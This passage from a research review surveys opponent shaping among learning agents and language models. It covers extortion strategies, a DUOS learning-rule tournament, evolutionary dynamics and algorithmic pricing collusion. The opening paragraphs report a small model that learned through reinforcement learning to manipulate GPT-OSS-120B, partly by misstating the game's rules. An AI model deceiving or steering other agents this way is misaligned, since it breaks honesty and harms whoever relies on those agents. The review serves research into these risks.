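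The same procedure did find one in GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model more than ten times the exploiter's size, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model was ahead in Trust-and-Split, and its lead kept growing. One of its tactics was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and its partner should claim less, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, gave a similar result after about 150 steps.

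Only the small model's weights changed in these runs. It learned to steer the larger model within a conversation, but the larger model started each new conversation unchanged. The training did not reward steering itself, so ordinary reinforcement learning against a fixed partner can be enough to produce this kind of manipulation.

### Extortion within a conversation

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether Press and Dyson's zero-determinant strategies can steer language models whose weights stay fixed. Five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against two extortionate and two generous versions of these strategies. Three were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models. Each model saw only the rules and the moves so far.

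The main measure was how much more often a model cooperated with generous partners than with extortionate ones. Among the reasoning models, the difference was 53 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 33 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 2 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. The two instruction-tuned models, Gemma and Llama, averaged −3 points. Gemma cooperated about equally often with all partners, while Llama cooperated more with extortionate partners than with generous ones. Llama was also 28 points more likely to cooperate after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

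Full cooperation is the best reply to both kinds of partner, so a model that maximised its own total would treat them almost the same. A large difference is therefore not a sign of good play. The reasoning models mostly refused extortion, which left both sides near the mutual-defection payoff. These partners never changed their rules, so refusing could not lead to better terms.

The models' written reasoning suggests a simpler cause. Qwen3 often assumed that its partner would cooperate with some probability $p$ and compared the expected payoffs of a single round, $3p$ for cooperating and $4p+1$ for defecting, which is higher for every $p$. But this calculation treats $p$ as fixed, whereas an extortioner cooperates more often after its partner has cooperated. This reasoning is more short-sighted than the naive update, which accounts for the opponent's later reactions in the same episode.

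Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. Qwen3's difference rose from 53 to 80 points. With the reminder, the model cooperated steadily with generous partners but still stopped cooperating with extortioners. The same sentence had little effect on the instruction-tuned model they tested. Their summary table lists the 80 points next to the three reasoning models' average of 29, which makes Qwen3's gain look larger than it was.

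Unconditional cooperators could also influence others in a group. Jung and colleagues had five copies of a model play each other with summaries of past behaviour but no names. When they instructed two of the five to remain cooperative, the other three cooperated more when the model was a reasoning model, but not when it was instruction-tuned.

### Other work from 2026

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces FoPO, a method for language models that adds an approximate LOLA-like term to an ordinary policy update. The approximation keeps the computation manageable. Models of several sizes improved at strategic reasoning after self-play with this term, including in games they were not trained on. But one training game was cooperative and the other competitive, so these results provide little evidence about situations in which both players gain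 from cooperation and each is tempted to defect.

*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) observes that researchers already have mixed-motive games for evaluating language models and software for training many agents together at scale, but that nobody has yet used this software to train agents in mixed-motive settings. The paper argues that redirecting the existing training would take fewer resources than building something new.

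### Larger models, and shaping that nobody trained for

The agents that learned to shape or resist shaping had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, appeared only as frozen opponents. It is therefore uncertain how the results carry over to the most capable deployed systems, especially since models without this training differ widely in how much they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models from seven developers through 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and shifted unpredictably between versions of the same model. Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, while the newest Google models cooperated until punishment became impossible and then always defected. A shaper that relies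 on threats would presumably have more influence over the Google models, because their cooperation seems to depend on the prospect of punishment.

Size alone doesn't seem to protect a language model from opponent shaping. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models in a hide-and-seek game against a program that models how another agent learns. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored −13.0 and −16.1. Larger models and more reasoning effort brought no steady improvement, though the comparison is rough because the runs differed in prompts and other settings.

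No published case appears to show a language model steering another model's weight updates without being trained to do so. The nearest example comes from Weis and colleagues, who found that extortion emerged among small recurrent networks even though nothing in their training referred to shaping. An agent could steer a deployed model's weights only if the developer trained that model on their conversations. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained their naive learners on their interactions after every 20 rounds, which made them far easier to steer than a model whose weights stay fixed between releases.

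## Tournaments and selection among learning rules (2026)

When Foerster and colleagues compared learning rules in 2017, a player did better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two the opponent used. By 2026 there were many more rules, and Lee and colleagues entered nine in a round robin of the iterated prisoner's dilemma and ran similar tournaments in four other games. One entrant was their own method, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), which learns its update rule through training.

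### An update rule found by training

DUOS uses two networks. A small one plays the game, and the *meta-network* adjusts it after every match of 20 rounds.

In the matrix games, the small network plays a memory-one policy. For each of the policy's five situations, the meta-network receives how often the situation arose, how often the opponent cooperated in it, and the agent's probability of cooperating and average reward. The meta-network also receives the agent's own payoffs and keeps a memory of earlier matches. It then changes the log-odds of cooperating in each situation, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by at most 1 in either direction. One update can therefore raise a 50% chance of cooperating to at most 73%, and two updates can raise it to at most 88%. M-FOS, in contrast, can switch to any policy between matches.

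Training treats these changes as actions. Lee and colleagues simulated learning runs of 100 matches, added random noise to the changes, and reinforced the noisy changes that led to high returns later in the run. If $\eta$ holds the meta-network's weights and $\tilde y_k$ the noisy changes after match $k$, each match contributes

$$(G_k - b_k)\,\nabla_\eta \log \bar\pi_\eta(\tilde y_k \mid \mathcal H_k)$$

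to the gradient. $\mathcal H_k$ is what the agent has seen so far, and $G_k$ is a weighted sum of its returns in all later matches. The baseline $b_k$ is the average of that sum in three other runs from the same starting policies. This is a policy gradient one level up, so it doesn't differentiate through the opponent's learning.

The training opponents were copies of DUOS (40%), naive learners (40%), and players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected (10% each). After training, the meta-network stays fixed, and the playing network starts each new learning run with a random policy.

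### The scores in five games

The games were the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies, Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Coin Game. In the four matrix games, each pair of trained agents played 128 learning runs of 50 matches. The entrants had very different information about their opponents:

| Entrant in the matrix games | What it knows about its opponent |
|---|---|
| DUOS, SHAPER, COALA-PG | Its moves |
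| M-FOS, naive learner | Its policy in the last match |
| LOLA, POLA | Its moves and payoffs, plus an assumption that it learns naively |
| Reciprocator | Its policy and payoffs, plus 2,048 unscored practice matches per update |

The ninth entrant, M-FOS-H, is a version of M-FOS that sees only moves.

Lee and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the best entrant in each game got 1 and the worst got 0. Four methods played all five games:

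| | Prisoner's dilemma | Matching pennies | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Coin Game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.727 | 0.680 | 0.815 |
| SHAPER | 0.631 | 1.000 | 0.032 | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.713 |
| M-FOS | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.844 | 0.614 |
| Naive | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.868 | 0.637 | 0.302 | 0.391 |

The ranking depends heavily on Chicken. All seven entrants in that game averaged between 1.34 and 1.56 points per round, and the rescaling stretches this small difference to the full range from 0 to 1. Without Chicken, SHAPER would lead with a mean of 0.88, ahead of DUOS with 0.81.

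DUOS played Chicken and Stag Hunt with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, so its results in those games show some ability to transfer. In the Coin Game it used a different kind of rule, which could only rescale the steps of an ordinary policy gradient. After training, this rule multiplied the steps by 0.99 to 1.00, so DUOS was in effect a naive learner in that game.

### Exploiters against exploiters

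The table shows part of the prisoner's dilemma tournament. Mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1.

| Row player's score against | M-FOS | SHAPER | LOLA | Naive | DUOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M-FOS** | – | 1.42 | 1.66 | 3.88 | 2.00 |
| **SHAPER** | 1.35 | – | 1.92 | 3.53 | 2.13 |
| **LOLA** | 1.53 | 1.77 | – | 2.90 | 2.76 |
| **Naive** | 1.08 | 1.57 | 2.60 | – | 0.90 |
| **DUOS** | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.58 | 3.96 | 2.93 |

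M-FOS earned 3.88 against the naive learner, which earned only 1.08. But SHAPER, COALA-PG and the two versions of M-FOS had all trained to exploit naive learners, and they earned only 1.04 to 1.42 against each other.

DUOS came first with an average score of 2.18, ahead of LOLA with 1.96, even though it scored less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. The ranking is by points rather than wins, as in Stewart and Plotkin's tournament, and DUOS never lost by more than 0.27. It lost to M-FOS by 2.00 to 1.73, but every other entrant scored less against M-FOS. DUOS still comes first with the naive learner removed, averaging 1.93 to LOLA's 1.83.

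### Steering with a policy that keeps changing

At the start of a learning run, DUOS and the naive learner each cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the last match, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. The naive learner's average payoff over the run was 0.90, less than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting, so DUOS must have exploited the learner's slow adaptation, as M-FOS and SHAPER did.

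Lee and colleagues tested whether DUOS's final policy could have produced this cooperation by itself. They replayed the runs with the naive learner starting from the same policy as before, but against DUOS's policy from the fiftieth match, held fixed throughout. In the last match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, and the DUOS policy earned 1.37 per round instead of 4.39.

The final policy can thus profit from a learner that already cooperates, but it can't make a learner cooperate. It was the earlier changes in DUOS's policy that led its opponent to cooperate. A different fixed policy could also have done this, because an extortioner like Press and Dyson's makes cooperation the best reply from the start. DUOS didn't need to end with such a policy, since its opponent was already cooperating.

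### Who yields in Chicken

In this version of Chicken, two drivers who swerve get 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. A crash gives both 0. M-FOS and SHAPER went straight and scored about 3.9 against the naive learner, which swerved and scored 0.98. Against each other, M-FOS scored 0.06 and SHAPER scored 0.26. DUOS also went straight against both of them and scored 0.11 and 0.07, but when two DUOS agents played each other, both swerved and they averaged 2.92.

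The naive learner came second in the game with 1.53, just ahead of DUOS with 1.52, because it yielded. The Reciprocator won with 1.56.

Lee and colleagues also trained a DUOS rule on Chicken itself and tested it in a field without SHAPER. Yielding is the best reply to an opponent that never swerves, and this rule yielded to M-FOS, scoring 0.98 instead of 0.11. Its average rose from 1.81 to 2.11, but it fell from first place to third because yielding also raised M-FOS's average from 1.60 to 2.31. The rule was also much easier to exploit, because yielding makes it profitable never to swerve. An opponent trained against it earned 0.89 per round more than tit-for-tat did, while an opponent trained against the rule from the prisoner's dilemma earned 0.02 more.

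### Training against exploiters

DUOS's basic training included no opponents trained to exploit it, so Lee and colleagues added six more rounds of training. In each round, they froze the current rule and trained an exploiter against it. The exploiter could see DUOS's policy for the next match before choosing its own. They then added the exploiter to the pool of opponents and resumed training the rule.

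The extra training helped most in matching pennies. Exploitability there was the difference between the payoff of a new exploiter trained against the finished rule and that of a player who plays 50/50. It fell from 0.376 per round to 0.144. DUOS had won three of its six pairings before the extra training and won all six afterwards, though some by tiny margins.

In the prisoner's dilemma, where tit-for-tat was the standard of comparison, exploitability fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, a difference that could be due to chance. The tournament score also barely changed, from 2.16 to 2.18. All these exploitability figures are lower bounds, since a stronger search might find a better exploiter.

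### Built-in cooperation and missing entrants

When DUOS trained against a copy of itself, Lee and colleagues credited both copies with the average of their two returns. This rewarded each copy for its partner's gains and made mutual cooperation the best possible result. In the tournament, two DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a run and in 99.8% by the end. Part of that cooperation came from the shared reward, as in Best Response Shaping.

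The rule still had to work out from the moves alone whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit it, and it did so even with copies from separate training runs. Agents can also learn such cooperation without shared rewards. M-FOS agents trained on their original schedule, moving from naive opponents to each other, averaged 2.99 in self-play although each was rewarded only for its own return. The tournament instead included an M-FOS agent trained only against naive learners, and its copies mostly defected against each other.

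Several methods known for cooperation were also missing or incomplete. Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues checked whether their versions of the older methods reproduced published results:

- LOQA learned the published policy in one of three runs with the settings from its paper, and in none of three with those from its released code. They left it out.
- Advantage Alignment failed in all six runs, and they left it out too. Its developers had not released their code for the prisoner's dilemma or printed the payoffs they used, so Lee and colleagues had to rebuild the experiment.
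- COALA-PG has no released code. A reconstruction learned to exploit naive learners, but it did not reproduce the cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues found in mixed training pools. The entrant was therefore an agent trained only to exploit.
- The Reciprocator passed its test in the prisoner's dilemma in all eight runs with the released code, but in none with the formula in its paper.

These failures left a field with many exploiters and few agents that had learned to cooperate with their own kind. Such a field favours a rule like DUOS, which can both exploit other agents and cooperate with its own kind. The failures don't prove that the original results were wrong, and they aren't evidence about larger games such as the climate simulation in which Duque and colleagues used Advantage Alignment.

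### Which rule a newcomer would adopt

A tournament average gives every opponent equal weight, but a rule that does well will spread, so its users will meet each other more often. If everyone in a population uses the same rule, a newcomer gains by using a different one if it earns more against the incumbents than the incumbents earn against each other.

For most rules, Lee and colleagues reported self-play scores only on a rescaled range. The self-play figures below, except the one for DUOS, are estimates that assume the bottom of that range is about 1. A pair of identical agents can't average less than 1 in this game, and the one other unscaled score suggests that the bottom is close to that. The estimates could be too low by about 0.2.

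| Incumbent rule | Incumbents against each other | Best newcomer | Naive newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.1 | DUOS, 3.96 | – |
| M-FOS | 1.0 | DUOS, 1.73 | 1.08 |
| M-FOS-H | 1.0 | DUOS or naive, 1.83 | 1.83 |
| SHAPER | 1.6 | DUOS, 1.93 | 1.57 |
| COALA-PG | 1.2 | Naive, 1.93 | 1.93 |
| POLA | 1.1 | SHAPER, 1.61 | 1.26 |
| LOLA | 1.8 | Naive, 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Reciprocator | 2.2 | LOLA, 2.72 | 1.93 |
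| DUOS | 2.93 | None (LOLA gets 2.76) | 0.90 |

In every population except one made up of DUOS learners, a newcomer can do better by choosing a different rule from the incumbents. DUOS learners can also enter each of the other populations, although their advantage over POLA is within the error of the estimates.

The *replicator equation* describes what happens in mixtures. If $x_i$ is the share of players who use rule $i$, and $A$ is the table of scores,

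$$\dot x_i = x_i\big[(Ax)_i - x^\top A x\big].$$

A rule spreads if it earns more than the population's average. With the estimates above, DUOS earns more than the average in every possible mixture of the nine rules, so it would spread from any starting share until it replaced the others. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) applies the same equation to the scores of language-model agents with different personas.

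Naive learners would therefore disappear if DUOS were available. Without it they might survive for a while, because naive learning is the best reply to LOLA. In a population of only these two rules, each does better when it is rare, and they would settle at roughly 70% LOLA and 30% naive learners. Naive learning had no such advantage in 2017, when the LOLA agents had exact information and cooperated almost fully. Here the LOLA agents had to estimate each other's policies and earned only about 1.8. The mixture would not last if the other rules were available too. A population of about 45% LOLA and 55% Reciprocators could keep out every other rule except DUOS, though naive learners would earn only slightly less than the residents (2.23 versus 2.32).

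If two copies of DUOS earned less than 2.76 with each other, LOLA could enter the population, so the shared reward in training may have decided the outcome. The M-FOS agents that averaged 2.99 with each other might have resisted DUOS, but nobody tested them against it.

In Chicken, naive learners could survive indefinitely. M-FOS earns 3.91 against naive learners, which earn about 2.5 against each other. But once M-FOS is common, its copies crash into each other and earn about 0.2, while a naive learner earns 0.98 against M-FOS by swerving. If only these two rules were present, about a third of the population would remain naive. A DUOS newcomer to that mixture would earn about 1.3, less than the average of 1.5, because it would keep crashing into M-FOS. But a population that started with DUOS would keep M-FOS out, so the result depends on which rules were common first.

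### Evolution of learning rules

Biologists have studied this kind of competition with simpler learning rules. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) compares a naive learner with one that has social preferences. Both try small random changes to a memory-one policy. The naive learner keeps a change if it raises its own payoff. When the two players' payoffs are close, the social learner usually keeps changes that raise the total payoff. When they aren't, it usually keeps changes that narrow the gap.

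Starting from mutual defection, the social learner begins to cooperate occasionally because that raises the pair's combined reward. Doing so lowers its own reward, so it then favours policies that cooperate only if its partner does, which gives a naive partner an incentive to cooperate. Pairs of naive learners reached mutual cooperation in about 6% of runs, but most pairs with at least one social learner reached it.

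Which rule spread depended on how long the players had to learn. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, naive learning took over, and with more than about 60, the social rule did. In between, the winner was whichever rule was common enough at the start. The exceptions were games in which naive pairs already reach the highest total payoff, even if they divide it unfairly. DUOS seems less sensitive to time, since it also came first in the prisoner's dilemma when Lee and colleagues counted only the first ten matches.

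Evolution can also act on what a learner finds rewarding. In *Learning to Cooperate* (Dridi and Akçay, 2018), all players learn by repeating rewarded actions, but they inherit different inner rewards for the four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma. "Selfish" players are rewarded only for defecting. "Realistic" players have rewards with the same sign as their real payoffs, so they enjoy mutual cooperation and dislike being exploited. Realistic players can always invade a Selfish population, because they learn to defect against Selfish players but sometimes learn to cooperate with each other.

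When the inner rewards could evolve freely, the simulated populations spent much of their time with rewards that favour conditional cooperation, but they also spent 15–20% of their time with Selfish rewards at every benefit-to-cost ratio. When games lasted only ten rounds, the Selfish type was the most common at every ratio, because it quickly learns to defect while the others are still learning what kind of opponent they face.

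Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, asked how closely a learner should follow its payoffs. Their players choose single-round actions and switch to the alternative with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi'-\pi)}},$$

where $\pi$ is the current payoff, $\pi'$ is what the other action would have earned, and $\beta$ is the learner's sensitivity. At $\beta = 0$ the player flips a coin, and at a very high $\beta$ it switches only when switching pays.

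In most prisoner's dilemmas, sensitivity evolved upwards without limit and average payoffs fell, since more sensitive learners defect more reliably. In the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as Chicken, sensitivity often settled at a finite value (5.58 in the main example). There a noisy learner can push a more sensitive one into yielding. Suppose a player with $\beta = 2$ is in the equilibrium it likes less, where it yields and gets 0.1. Refusing to yield would lower its payoff only to 0, so it refuses with probability 0.45, and the more sensitive opponent soon yields. In its preferred equilibrium, the noisy player would lose 0.5 by switching, so it switches with probability only 0.27. It therefore spends more time in the equilibrium that favours it.

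The noisy learner gains from responding weakly to its payoffs, much as the slowly adapting hosts of Hilbe and colleagues did. Other models of competition give similar results. McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021) found in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* that a learner can exploit others by influencing them to take the less rewarding action. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) showed in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* that biased valuations of actions evolve readily, and that selection then often makes learners diverge. The tournament scores in Chicken are consistent with this, since committed exploiters and yielding naive learners each do best when rare.

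### When firms choose how fast to learn

Companies that use pricing algorithms face a similar choice. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, let players choose a pretrained pricing policy together with a rule for adapting it. For each of three kinds of algorithm, they found at least one equilibrium with collusive prices when the firms had equal costs. With Q-learners, collusion weakened when the firms had less time or unequal costs. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), the equilibrium settings for Q-learners change greatly when success is measured only by the final policies, ignoring profits made during learning.

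*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) showed that even a naive learner's learning rate can influence a rival. Two firms play a prisoner's dilemma in which a high price is cooperation and a low price is defection. Their algorithms adjust single-round prices by gradient ascent and always end at low prices, but each firm chooses its algorithm's learning rate to maximise its profits before prices get there.

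In one example, cutting its price gains a firm 1 against a high-priced rival and 2 against a low-priced one. A firm that learns faster therefore gives its rival a stronger reason to cut prices too. If both firms start with a 90% chance of setting the high price and the rival's learning rate is 1, the firm's best learning rate is about 0.91. For some payoffs of this kind, both firms choose moderate rates in equilibrium, which keeps prices high for longer.

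If the gain from defecting is at least as large against a cooperator as against a defector, learning faster is always better. The prisoner's dilemmas used by Lee and colleagues and by Foerster and colleagues both meet this condition, so naive learners that choose single actions would gain nothing from slowing down in either game. Learning slowly can help in these games only if the players' policies respond to each other's moves.
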